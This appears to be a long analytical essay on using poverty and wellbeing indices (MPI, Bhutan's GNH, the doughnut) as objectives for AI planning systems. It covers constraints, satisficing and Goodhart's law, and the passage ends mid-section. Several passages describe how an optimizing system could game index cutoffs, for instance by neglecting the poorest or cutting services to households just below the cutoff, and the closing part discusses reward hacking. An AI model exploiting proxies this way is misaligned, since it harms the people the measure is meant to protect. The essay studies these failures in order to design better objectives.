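**M₀ = ⅓ × H + ⅔ × (average excess of scores over k, as a share of the largest possible excess)**

Data from a 2011 survey of Cameroon suggest how a system told to reduce the number of poor people could spend a real budget. In the city of Douala, 6.7% of people were poor, and 82% of those had MPI deprivation scores below 40%. Removing one suitable deprivation would take any of them out of poverty. In the Extrême-Nord region, 86.7% were poor, and their average score was 62%. Someone with that score would need to escape at least two health or education deprivations, or all six in living standards. If each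 deprivation cost the same to remove, the system could take more people out of poverty with the same money in Douala, although the need was far greater in Extrême-Nord.

The Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) does not count the deprivations of people whose deprivation scores fall below its poverty cutoff. UNDP's *Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) finds that 27.8% of people in Vanuatu are poor and that their average score is 42.1%, which gives an MPI of 0.117. Another 26.5% have scores just below the cutoff. A system minimising the MPI would gain nothing by helping them unless the help kept them from becoming poor.

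An AI given this target could even make people worse off without worsening its score. A household with no deprivations could lose its electricity, clean water, toilet, cooking fuel and sound roof and still score only 5/18, which is below the poverty cutoff. The death of a child adds 3/18, so it would not count either if the household had no other deprivations. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues note that the MPI is compensatory in this sense, because doing well in several indicators can keep a person below the cutoff despite serious deprivations in others.

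If a drought forced the system to disconnect one household's water, the choice would also depend on the poverty cutoff. Disconnecting a household at 5/18 would raise the total of people's scores by 6/18 for each member. Disconnecting one that was already poor would raise it by only 1/18 per member and leave the headcount unchanged. The system would choose a household with few deprivations if one were available, but would otherwise choose the poorest household over one just below the cutoff.

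The cutoff within each indicator creates similar incentives. Shortening a walk for water from 31 minutes to 29 removes a deprivation, while shortening it from three hours to 40 minutes does not. A household whose best-educated member has five years of schooling counts the same as one in which nobody has been to school. A system would therefore fund a sixth year of schooling in the first household before sending anyone in the second to school.

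### Measures without the cliff

Alkire and Foster's 2009 paper includes versions of the measure that respond to the depth of each deprivation. They define the gap as a person's shortfall from the cutoff, divided by the cutoff. If the cutoff is six years of schooling, someone with five years has a gap of 1/6 and someone with none has a gap of 1. M₁ replaces each yes-or-no deprivation with its gap, and M₂ replaces it with the square of the gap. Each extra year up to the sixth therefore counts equally under M₁, while the first year counts 11 times as much as the sixth under M₂.

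These versions work only for indicators where the size of a gap can be meaningfully measured. This is true of years of schooling, but not of cooking fuel, where the gap between dung and charcoal has no meaningful size. The index also still jumps at k, because it drops all of a person's remaining deprivations when they fall below that cutoff.

Other variants change how the measure treats deprivation scores. The *net count*, which Alkire and Foster describe in the 2016 paper, includes only the part of a score above k. The *squared count* averages the squares of poor people's scores, so each further deprivation adds more than the last. The table shows both counts for the town of 100 people.

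| Measure | Before | After helping the 30 at the cutoff | After helping the 10 poorest | Who gets the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount, k = 1/3 | 40% | 10% | 40% | People at the cutoff |
| M₀, k = 1/3 | 0.183 | 0.083 | 0.167 | People at the cutoff |
| M₀, union | 0.183 | 0.167 | 0.167 | Either |
| Net count, k = 1/3 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.050 | The poorest |
| Squared count, k = 1/3 | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.078 | People at the cutoff |
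| Squared count, union | 0.103 | 0.093 | 0.078 | The poorest |

The union approach removes the jump, but M₀ then falls by the same amount whichever of the two groups is helped. Squaring the count isn't enough by itself either, because the jump at one third outweighs the extra priority for the poorest. Under the net count, help goes to the poorest, but anyone at or below k still gets nothing. Only the squared count with the union approach gives priority to the poorest and also counts every deprivation.

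Alkire and Foster (2019) argue in *The Role of Inequality in Poverty Measurement* that the union approach makes the headcount useless for deciding whom to help, especially when there are many indicators. This objection matters less for an optimizing system than for statisticians, because the system can use the full scores and doesn't need a list of who is poor. But the union approach also counts deprivations caused by survey errors or people's own choices, and the system would spend money trying to remove them.

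### Breakdown by indicator or sensitivity to inequality

Governments value M₀ partly because they can break it down by indicator. If Hⱼ is the share of the population that is both poor and deprived in indicator j, and wⱼ is the indicator's weight, then:

**M₀ = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + … + w_dH_d**

The Cameroonian regions of Adamaoua and Est had almost the same M₀ in 2011, at 0.269 and 0.274. But 20.5% of people in Adamaoua were poor and lived with a child who was out of school, compared with 13.0% in Est. The shares who were poor and deprived in sanitation were 25.1% in Adamaoua and 50.8% in Est. A government could use this breakdown to put more money into schools in Adamaoua and toilets in Est.

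The squared count doesn't have such a breakdown, and Alkire and Foster proved in 2016 that this is unavoidable. They define two properties. *Dimensional breakdown* means that, once the poor are identified, the measure is a weighted sum of terms that each depend on only one indicator. *Dimensional transfer* means that the measure must fall when a poor person with more deprivations swaps some of them with a better-off poor person, so that neither is then at least as well off as the other in everything. If such a swap is possible, no measure that treats people alike can have both properties.

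For example, suppose Cara and Dan are poor and there are six equally weighted indicators. Cara lacks two things, and Dan lacks those two plus water and electricity. If Cara's electricity goes to Dan, each of them lacks three things. Inequality between them has fallen, so dimensional transfer requires the measure to fall too.

To see why it can't, suppose instead that Cara and Dan are alike in everything except electricity, which only Dan lacks. Moving the electricity from Cara to Dan then has the same effect as swapping their names, so the measure must stay the same. If each indicator has its own term, the electricity term must stay the same too. That term doesn't depend on water or anything else, so it also stays the same in the original example, and so does the whole measure.

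Datt (2017), in *Distribution-sensitive multidimensional poverty measures*, criticised counting measures for ignoring how deprivations are spread among the poor. He proposed dividing up measures that do respond to inequality with the *Shapley value*, which averages what each indicator adds over every order in which it could enter the calculation. Alkire and Foster found in 2019 that this can give counterintuitive results, but that it gives a simple formula for the squared count:

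**Squared count = w₁H₁A₁ + w₂H₂A₂ + … + w_dH_dA_d**

Here Aⱼ is the average deprivation score of poor people who are deprived in indicator j. An indicator contributes more if the people deprived in it are also deprived in many others. The terms are no longer separate, because giving someone electricity also lowers the contributions of water and schooling.

Alkire and Foster recommend keeping M₀ as the main measure and publishing the squared count beside it. This makes sense for governments, because the breakdown of M₀ shows each ministry what to work on. An AI system, by contrast, can calculate how each action affects the whole measure without a breakdown, but it will ignore inequality among the poor unless its objective accounts for it. Designers could therefore use the squared count as the system's objective and the breakdown of M₀ to explain its decisions to people.

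### How governments have used counting measures

Colombia's official index has the same form as M₀. The government's development plan for 2010 to 2014 used it to set a target of reducing the share of people in multidimensional poverty to about 22%. The official share fell from 30.4% in 2010 to 21.9% in 2014. Colombia's economy also grew quickly in those years, so the fall doesn't show how much the target contributed.

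The target applied to the headcount, which creates the strongest incentive to help people just above the cutoff. Media coverage adds to this incentive. Our World in Data notes that the media tend to report the share of people who are poor because it is easy to understand. The public may therefore judge a government by H even if the government calculates M₀.

Alkire and Foster cite Colombia and Costa Rica as governments that have used the breakdown by indicator in practice. It can help to divide resources between sectors, design policies and monitor progress. They caution that governments need further analysis before they can base a policy on the figures, because deprivations are often connected. For example, a child may be out of school because she spends the day fetching water, and then a well could do more for attendance than another classroom.

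In May 2009, Alkire and Foster (2009) advised Coneval, the council that evaluates Mexico's social policy, that M₀ was "a natural pick". Mexico adopted an unusual set of weights, with half on income and the other half split equally among six social deprivations. A person must score above one half to count as poor, so they must have a low income and at least one social deprivation. Mexico measures intensity with the net count.

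An AI system given this index as its objective could lower it substantially by raising incomes alone. Suppose someone has a low income and all six social deprivations. Raising their income just above the line would remove their whole contribution to the index, and so would fixing all six deprivations. If a cash transfer were cheaper, the system would choose it and then have no reason to provide the person with schooling or health care.

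UNDP reports that 33 of the 89 countries with trend data at least halved their Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) in under 15 years. China did so in four years, with the share of people who were multidimensionally poor falling from 9.5% in 2010 to 4.2% in 2014. These figures show that large, rapid reductions are possible, but not that governments achieved them by targeting the index. Showing that would require a comparison with similar countries that didn't use it.

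### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index

Bhutan uses the same method to measure how many people have enough for a good life. Its Gross National Happiness (GNH) Index has 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains: health, education, living standard, governance, environment, time use, culture, community and psychological wellbeing. Each indicator has a cutoff for sufficiency, and a person's score is the weighted share of indicators in which they reach it. Alkire and colleagues describe the bands:

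| Share of indicators with sufficiency | Classification |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Unhappy |
| 50% to 66.6% | Narrowly happy |
| 66.7% to below 77% | Moderately happy |
| 77% or more | Deeply happy |

The government concentrates on people who have not reached sufficiency in two thirds of the indicators. The index equals 1 minus the product of the share of people below that level and the average share of indicators in which they lack sufficiency. That product is an M₀ for wellbeing.

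Bhutan uses the index to screen policies, design programmes and guide district budgets. It has also extended the approach to certifying private companies' activities. The 2022 results showed that some poorer regions had higher wellbeing than prosperous towns, because people there had stronger communities and cultural practices, better psychological wellbeing and a better environment. An income measure would have directed attention away from the towns' problems.

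The two-thirds cutoff is meant to allow for different ways of living. Someone who never went to school may be self-taught, and someone else may not care for community events. Alkire and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage over dashboards and composites.

An optimizing system would use this freedom to neglect some domains entirely. The GNH Index would reach its maximum if everyone had sufficiency in six of the nine domains. If governance, the environment and community life were the most expensive to improve, a system could let all three collapse for the whole country without lowering the score. The cutoff is supposed to let each person decide what to do without, but the system would make that decision for them based on cost. To preserve that purpose, designers would need to ask people which indicators they want to leave out.

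The makers of Bhutan's Gross National Happiness (GNH) index warned that an index can't include every relevant aspect of GNH and must be accompanied by detailed analysis of policies and local conditions. Alkire and Kovesdi (2020) quote this warning in *A Birdseye View of Well-being*, where they build a trial version of the index for the United Kingdom. They found that 44% of people had satisfactory wellbeing, with rates of 53% among white people and 27% among Black people. They present these results as an illustration of the method because the survey lacked good data on several parts of life.

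### The case for a counting measure alongside GDP

Alkire and colleagues (2025) recommend that the UN publish counting measures of poverty and wellbeing alongside GDP. They propose the existing global MPI, a version with higher standards for countries where acute poverty is rare, national poverty indices for every country, and eventually a global wellbeing index modelled on Bhutan's. They judge that counting measures meet all eight of their criteria for a good measure, while dashboards and composites fail several.

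Their strongest argument is that, of the three types, only counting measures capture overlapping deprivations, as the two villages illustrate. Their claim about sustainability is weaker. They reason that a measure with cutoffs doesn't always reward having more, so it might be compatible with the planet's limits, but they acknowledge that nobody currently checks whether it is. Cutoffs remove the reward for excess, but a system could still use up forests or fuel to bring everyone to sufficiency.

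They also argue that counting measures guide policy better than composites, because a composite's trade-offs between indicators change with the indicators' levels. They are right that M₀ improves whenever a poor person escapes a deprivation. But the value of an improvement also changes in M₀, and much more abruptly, because of the jump at k.

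## Floors and ceilings as constraints

Counting measures use thresholds to decide who is poor, but a threshold can also limit what an optimizing system may do. A floor is a minimum that an indicator must reach, such as a healthy life expectancy of 71 years. A ceiling is a maximum it must not exceed, such as a yearly carbon budget. The same floor can lead to very different results depending on whether designers treat it as a constraint, include it in the objective or have the system stop once the indicator reaches it.

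### Three uses of a threshold

In the earlier hypothetical example, the government has a budget of 1, and a unit of money buys 3 units of health, 2 of education or 1 of safety. A system maximising the arithmetic mean spends the whole budget on health. Suppose the government now wants each outcome to reach at least 0.3.

If the floor is a constraint, the system has to spend 0.1 on health, 0.15 on education and 0.3 on safety. It puts the remaining 0.45 into health, which still raises the mean fastest, and reaches outcomes of (1.65, 0.3, 0.3).

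The government could instead put the floor in the objective by subtracting a penalty from the total of the three outcomes for each unit of shortfall. Whether the system meets the floor then depends on the size of the penalty. A unit of safety costs as much as 3 units of health, so buying it instead of health lowers the total by 2, and the system will buy it only if the penalty is above 2. A unit of education costs as much as 1.5 units of health, so a penalty above 0.5 is enough for education. With a penalty of 1, the system meets the education floor and spends nothing on safety.

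The floor can also be a target at which the system stops. In that case, it spends 0.55 of the budget to bring all three outcomes to 0.3 and leaves the rest for other uses. Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, called this *satisficing*. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) distinguishes it from maximising in that a satisficing system aims for a range of acceptable outcomes and changes its behaviour once it reaches that range.

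| Use of the floor | Health, education, safety | Money left over |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 3, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 per unit of shortfall | 2.55, 0.3, 0 | 0 |
| Constraint | 1.65, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 |
| Stopping target | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.45 |

The system can enforce floors by discarding every plan that misses one before it compares the rest. Rescaling the indicators can't create a floor because, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out, the arithmetic mean would still let a high score in one dimension offset a missed floor in another.

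### Shadow prices

A constraint has no weight, but it can still lower the best achievable score. Its *shadow price* is how much that score falls per unit of tightening. Raising the safety floor from 0.30 to 0.31 moves 0.01 of the budget out of health. Health falls by 0.03 and safety rises by 0.01, so the total falls by 0.02. The shadow price of the safety floor is therefore 2, and that of the education floor is 0.5. If a floor were replaced by a penalty per unit of shortfall, the system would still meet it whenever the penalty exceeded the shadow price. The health floor has a shadow price of zero because health is already far above it.

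The weights in an arithmetic mean fix the trade-off between normalised scores in advance, whereas a shadow price depends on circumstances. If a unit of money bought only 0.5 units of safety, the shadow price of the safety floor would be 5. If it bought 4 units, the system would put its spare money into safety even without the floor, so the shadow price would be zero.

A government that sets a floor may therefore not know what it has agreed to give up. In an emissions trading scheme, by contrast, the government fixes a ceiling on emissions, and the permit price shows roughly what it costs to emit one tonne less. Designers of a planning system could have it report the shadow price of every floor and ceiling, so that officials can reconsider any limit whose shadow price they would not defend in public.

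### When no plan meets every floor

The budget can cover a floor of at most about 0.545 in all three domains, which is the level that a system maximising the minimum reaches. Floors of 0.6 would cost 1.1, more than the budget, so the designers would need a rule for choosing which floor to miss and by how much.

| Rule for floors of 0.6 | Health, education, safety | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
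| Priority order: health, education, safety | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Priority order: safety, education, health | 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Least total shortfall | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Smallest possible largest shortfall | 0.545, 0.545, 0.545 | 0.16 |

Minimising the total shortfall favours some indicators over others, because the system will fall short wherever improvement takes the most resources. Safety suffers for the same reason as under the arithmetic mean. Designers could count a shortfall in safety more heavily, but they would then be choosing weights again.

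A priority order avoids weights but can sacrifice a lot of one outcome for a little of another. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) combines such an order with a separate survival floor. It builds on the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of aspiration adaptation, in which a decision-maker has a target level for each goal and adjusts it over time. If some option meets all the current targets and there is room for improvement, the system raises the target for the most urgent goal. If there is no room, it keeps the targets unchanged and chooses among the acceptable options in order of urgency.

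An AI agent may also fail to notice that its targets conflict. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent that had to sort items into a usable hierarchy of clusters. The engineers set targets for the clusters' coherence, genre purity and median size. The agent never met all three at once in 15 runs and more than 150 iterations, and it never questioned whether doing so was feasible. The engineers concluded that the conflict was structural and that more tuning would not resolve it. A public planning system should report such a conflict early, because choosing which floor to miss is a political decision.

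### On average, with high probability or for everyone

A floor also needs a definition of what counts as meeting it. Suppose a utility has to supply a village of 1,000 people with 50 litres of water each per day. It costs $10 per person to connect 950 of them and $500 per person to connect the other 50, who live in the hills. Each connection can carry up to 100 litres a day, and the utility minimises connection costs.

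| Floor | Cheapest way to meet it | Cost | People without water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 litres on average | Connect 500 people and give each 100 litres | $5,000 | 500 |
| 50 litres for at least 95% of people | Connect everyone outside the hills | $9,500 | 50 |
| 50 litres for every person | Connect everyone | $34,500 | 0 |

If a utility supplies water to a village of 1,000 people, a floor on the average supply allows one person's surplus to make up for another's shortage, which floors are supposed to prevent. A floor that must be met for 95% of people stops that, but it lets the utility leave the same 50 people short of water permanently. If the 95% referred to days instead of people, the whole village could go without water on one day in 20. A system that searches for the cheapest solution will find these gaps, so designers have to say whether a floor applies across people, across time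 or across possible futures.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, call for protection against unacceptable losses within particular dimensions or groups. In the village, a floor for each group would be a compromise. A 95% floor for the people in the hills would require the utility to connect at least 48 of them.

### The case for having enough

The philosophical basis for floors is *sufficientarianism*, the view that what matters most is whether people have enough. Harry Frankfurt defended it in 1987 with an example in which ten people each need five units of a resource to survive and only forty units exist. Equal shares would give everyone four units, so all ten would die. Giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. A system that maximises the minimum would choose equal shares, while one that maximises the number of people who reach the floor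 would give eight people five units each.

Theories of human need, such as those of Len Doyal, Ian Gough and Manfred Max-Neef, support setting floors in each dimension as well as for each person. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues argue that wellbeing depends more on sufficient levels in all the essential domains than on very high levels in a few.

In 2007 the philosopher Paula Casal separated two claims that sufficientarians often make together: the positive claim that it is especially important for people to have enough, and the negative claim that the distribution above that threshold doesn't matter. Designers who use a floor as a constraint need only the positive claim, because the system can still pursue other goals, including equality, once everyone has enough. The negative claim is harder to defend, since it would allow all further gains to go to people who are already rich.

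The main objection to a strict floor is that it can require large sacrifices for tiny gains. In the budget example, suppose the first 0.29 units of safety cost 0.29 as before, but the last 0.01 costs 0.4, perhaps because the remaining dangerous roads cross remote mountains. A system that stopped at 0.29 could reach 1.68 in health, but meeting the safety floor of 0.3 lowers health to 0.48. Few people would accept that exchange. It is also hard to believe that such a small increase in safety separates disaster from an acceptable outcome.

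Designers could respond by setting a maximum shadow price, for example 20 units of health per unit of safety. The system would then meet the safety floor unless doing so meant giving up more health than that. This turns the constraint into a large penalty, so the floor stops protecting people when it is hardest to meet, which may be when they most need it. A maximum seems reasonable for road safety, but designers may want a ban on forced resettlement to hold regardless of the gains from breaking it.

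### The doughnut

The best-known combination of floors and ceilings is the *doughnut*, which the economist Kate Raworth introduced in 2012. Its inner ring represents the minimum people need, and its outer ring the limits on damage to the planet. The goal is to bring humanity into the space between the rings. *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* (Fanning and Raworth, 2025) tracks both rings with 35 indicators in 12 social and 9 ecological dimensions.

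Most of the social indicators measure the share of people below a minimum standard. Planetary overshoot is the excess over a boundary divided by the distance between the pre-industrial level and that boundary. The concentration of carbon dioxide was about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and its boundary is 350, so 416 parts per million is an overshoot of 94%.

| Indicator | Limit | 2000–2001 | 2021–2022 |
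|---|---|---|---|
| People who are undernourished | 0% | 13% | 10% |
| People without safely managed drinking water | 0% | 39% | 37% |
| People living under an autocratic regime | 0% | 46% | 71% |
| Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, parts per million | At most 350 | 370 | 416 |
| Nitrogen in fertiliser, million tonnes a year | At most 62 | 134 | 193 |
| Forest, million square kilometres | At least 48 | 39 | 38 |

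Between 2000 and 2022 the median social shortfall fell from 47% to 35% of the world's population, while the median ecological overshoot rose from 75% to 96%. Global GDP more than doubled over the same period. Humanity now exceeds at least six of the nine planetary boundaries. Fanning and Raworth estimate that the richest fifth of countries, with 15% of the world's people, cause more than 40% of the overshoot. The poorest two fifths, with 42% of the people, have more than 60% of the shortfall.

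These limits could not serve directly as constraints today, because no available plan would satisfy them all. Fanning and Raworth calculate that social progress would have to be about five times as fast as it has been to end the shortfall by 2030. For some ecological limits, including carbon dioxide concentration, they doubt that ending the overshoot by 2050 is physically possible. Designers would therefore need limits that tighten over time, and a rule for what to do when a country misses one.

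They would also need a model that connects the two rings. Fanning and Raworth acknowledge that their framework has no directly traceable link between social and ecological indicators, so it can't show how much energy or material it would take to bring everyone above the floors.

The measurements have thresholds of their own. For child mortality, everyone in a country counts as falling short if more than 25 in 1,000 children there die before the age of five. If a country of a billion people moved from 26 to 25, the whole population would stop counting as falling short, although most of the deaths would continue. The medians can also hide extreme values. The overshoot for hazardous chemicals more than doubled, from 1,455% to 3,174%, but it was already so far above the median that no increase could have changed the median. A system should therefore use the separate limits rather than the medians.

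### Optimal, sustainable and safe policies

Designers wouldn't need to impose such limits if maximising welfare reliably kept a society within them. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) tests this in a simple model. The environment is either prosperous or degraded. When it is prosperous, society can put low pressure on it for a modest reward with no risk of collapse, or high pressure for a larger reward with some risk. A degraded environment provides no reward and can recover only under low pressure.

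They compared a cautious policy, which always uses low pressure, with a risky one, which uses high pressure whenever the environment is prosperous. They classified each policy in three ways:

- It is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected value, after discounting future rewards.
- It is *sustainable* if this expected value stays above an acceptable minimum in every state that society eventually visits.
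- It is *safe* if society eventually stays in the prosperous state.

Their formulas make it easy to work out cases. If δ is the chance of collapse, ρ the chance of recovery, γ the discount factor and r the high reward, the risky policy has these values:

**Prosperous state: r × (1 − δ) × (1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ)**

**Degraded state: r × (1 − δ) × ργ / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ)**

The table applies them with a high reward of 1, a low reward of 0.5 and a recovery chance of 0.2. The cautious policy eventually stays in the prosperous state, where it is worth 0.5.

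| Chance of collapse | Discount factor | Acceptable minimum | Risky policy, prosperous / degraded | Optimal policy | Is it sustainable? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.83 / 0.14 | Risky | No | No |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.68 / 0.44 | Risky | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 / 0.23 | Cautious | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.36 / 0.23 | Cautious | No | Yes |

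Barfuss and colleagues found that policies can show all eight combinations of being optimal or not, sustainable or not, and safe or not, so none of these criteria guarantees another. Across the whole range of parameters, the three criteria agreed in about 45% of cases. The most common disagreement was a policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. Disagreements remained even when society gave the future the same weight as the present.

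In the last row of the table, the limits conflict. The acceptable minimum is higher than the reward from low pressure, so no policy is both safe and sustainable. Barfuss and colleagues call the overlap of these two properties a safe and just operating space. In their model, it exists only if the reward from low pressure is at least as high as the minimum.

They also made rough estimates for real systems. If business as usual would trigger a climate collapse within about 20 years, all three criteria favour caution. If it would take 50 years or more, maximising welfare is likely to favour the risky policy. For farmland that degrades over about a century, it very likely does. These estimates treat the climate as having only two states, so they can't guide policy in detail, but they do show how an optimizer that would avoid a fast danger can fail to avoid a slow one.

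One weakness of the definition of sustainability is that it uses expected future value, so the risky policy in the second row counts as sustainable even though people receive nothing until the environment recovers. A floor on each year's reward would exclude that policy. Barfuss and colleagues suggest maximising welfare among the policies that are both safe and sustainable, which in effect uses the two criteria as constraints.

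### Teaching a system to respect constraints

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, a system learns to maximise a reward while keeping one or more costs below set limits. If J is the expected reward of a policy π, Cₖ is the expected cost for constraint k and dₖ is its limit, the problem is:

**Maximise J(π), subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k**

A common approach replaces this with a single score in which each constraint has a multiplier, λₖ:

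**J(π) − Σ λₖ × (Cₖ(π) − dₖ)**

When the system violates a constraint during training, that constraint's multiplier rises and the violation counts for more. When the system is well within the limit, the multiplier falls and the reward counts for more again. Training therefore searches for the shadow prices, so designers only have to choose the limits.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed why setting constraints can be easier than choosing weights. They trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy up 99% of the time. They first tried seven penalties for each requirement. With one requirement, many of the penalties worked. With two, only 2 of 49 combinations produced a character that met both requirements and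 did well at the task, and with three, none of the 343 combinations worked.

Roy and colleagues then expressed each requirement as a limit on how often a behaviour could occur. This worked well for single constraints, but with five at once the character met them all and failed to reach the goal. They fixed this by adding a constraint that the character succeed in 99% of attempts. A wellbeing system with many ceilings and a weak objective could fail in the same way, by doing very little.

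They also tested an impossible constraint, that the character never touch the ground. The constraint's multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed. Limiting the multipliers to shares of a fixed total kept training stable.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should generally stop using fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. They are criticising weighted sums that reward an indicator at every level, not penalties that apply only below a floor. In the budget example, safety stays at zero until its extra weight reaches 2. Above 2, the system spends everything on safety, so no weight makes it aim for 0.3.

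Ramirez and colleagues prove the same point for a problem with a curved trade-off. The system minimises cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while sin(x) must not exceed a limit ε. The solution lies at the limit, where the shadow price is ε/√(1 − ε²). If the system minimises cos(x) + c × sin(x) instead, any c below 1 makes it exceed the limit, and any c above 1 pushes sin(x) to zero. Even setting c equal to the shadow price doesn't produce the solution. Adjusting c during training does produce it, provided the developers damp the swings in c.

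In a small classification experiment, Ramirez and colleagues required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. None of 20 fixed penalties landed within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of 20 settings for how fast the multiplier adjusts did. At the target, the model was 84% accurate, compared with 74% under the fixed penalty that came closest. They note that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, but each attempt takes a full training run.

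Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability matters most for public decisions. A system either meets a stated limit or misses it, and anyone can see when an official relaxes the limit. Lowering a penalty has the same effect but looks like a technical adjustment. They accept that penalties are better for preferences without a clear threshold, and they warn that a system that meets a constraint in training may violate it in use.

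Newer work applies constraints to large models. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) adapted a popular training method that samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each relative to the others. They found that adding up the reward and the constraint terms before this comparison distorts the multipliers, because changing one also changes the influence of the others. Putting each component on a common scale before adding them up largely solved the problem.

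They tested the method on a driving model with a target of 99% for each of three constraints: avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, staying on the drivable area and driving in the correct direction. The table shows results on difficult real scenes. The overall score, from 0 to 1, combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Training | On the drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress | Overall score |
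|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Equal fixed weights | 66.1% | 90.8% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Tuned fixed weights | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Reward of zero after any violation | 80.0% | 89.7% | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Constraints with a 99% target | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Fixed weights made the car faster but less safe than before training. The strict rule also did badly, because a reward of zero does not show which violation to fix first. The constraints worked best, but the car still left the drivable area in about 7% of scenes, and in 17% of a harder set of synthetic scenes. The 99% target guided training but did not guarantee the result. It also applied to an average across scenes, so the model could meet it overall and still fail regularly at one kind of junction.

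Girgis and colleagues also trained models to solve mathematics problems, with short answers as the objective and correctness as a constraint. Their largest model got 88.7% right. A method that weighted the two goals got 76.8% right, with answers half as long. The constraint kept the model from sacrificing correctness for brevity, the failure that Yuan and colleagues found with summed rewards.

### Aiming for a range

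A constrained system still optimizes its objective as far as the constraints allow. Some researchers also want to remove the pressure to optimize, partly because extreme values of an indicator often mean that a system has exploited it.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues designed an agent with no quantity to maximise (*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, 2024). The user specifies an *aspiration set*, a region of acceptable totals for several indicators. In their example, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each on average.

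The algorithm starts by finding reference policies, one more than the number of indicators, whose expected results surround a point in the aspiration set. By mixing these policies, the agent can reach any expected result between theirs. At each step, the agent picks an action almost freely and calculates how often it can take that action, given that other actions must bring the expected totals back towards the set. It then updates the aspiration for the remaining steps to keep it achievable.

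Dima and colleagues proved that the expected totals always fall within the aspiration set if some policy can achieve this. The guarantee covers only expected values, so an agent that bought 20 oranges half of the time and none otherwise would satisfy the instruction. Users can partly avoid this problem by making the indicators record whether an event happens. The expected value is then a probability, so the aspiration can require, for example, at least a 95% chance that every district has power and at most a 1% chance of a flood.

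Because the agent is free to choose among actions, it can choose cautiously. It can prefer actions that make the totals less variable, resemble what people usually do, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause chaos. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising any of these criteria, since that would bring back the problem they are trying to solve. They suggest using the criteria to make some actions more likely than others.

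The guarantee requires a complete and correct model of the environment, with a finite number of states and no way to return to an earlier state. Such a model is realistic for a small planning problem but not for a national economy. Dima and colleagues expect that agents could learn the reference policies instead, and report promising early experiments with a single indicator.

Other designs give up less performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes satisficers, which take the first action above a threshold, and quantilizers, which choose at random from a top percentage of actions. It concludes that researchers still need to measure how much performance such methods sacrifice for safety.

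A satisficing system can also learn how good its options are by trying them. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a rule that stops exploring as soon as it finds an action above its target level. The rule multiplies each action's share of past trials by how far its average reward is above or below the target, and picks the action with the highest result. Suppose the target is 0.6, action A has had 80% of the trials and averages 0.70, and action B has had 20% and averages 0.75. A scores 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 and B scores 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the system stays with A, although B is better.

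If the target were 0.9, both actions would fall short. A would score −0.16 and B −0.03, so the system would switch to B. As B's share of the trials grew, its score would fall below A's and the system would switch back. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* finds that exploration never settles when the target is too high. The main advantage of a stopping target is that the system stops, so an unreachable floor removes that advantage.

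A reachable range has a drawback too, because it permits waste. In the budget example, a range of 0.3 to 1 for each outcome would allow a system to stop at (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), although (0.9, 0.5, 0.4) is also affordable and better in every domain. Designers could have the system reject any plan if another plan in the range is better in at least one domain and no worse in the others. The system would then have to improve the outcomes until it ran out of money or reached the top of the range, which would restore much of the pressure to maximise.

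## What happens when the indicators are pushed

Averaging rules, floors and ceilings all act on indicator values, so they protect people only while those values reflect how people live. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control, a principle now known as Goodhart's law. It applies especially to AI systems because, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong enough optimization can turn small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation.

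### Why a good measure stops working

One cause is noise. Suppose a system picks the health programme with the best trial result out of 100, and half the variation in results is real and half is measurement error. The chosen programme is probably both good and lucky. If the real differences and the errors both follow a bell curve, its true advantage over the average programme will be about half of what the trial showed. The system still does better than it would by choosing at random, so noise of this kind leads to disappointment more than harm.

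Extreme values are more dangerous, because a relationship that holds among ordinary options can fail among the rare ones that a search tends to select. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers to a question. Before training, a model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a poor one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If only the poor answer has that feature, the reward is 0.54 for the good answer, 0.36 for the mediocre one and 0.64 for the poor one.

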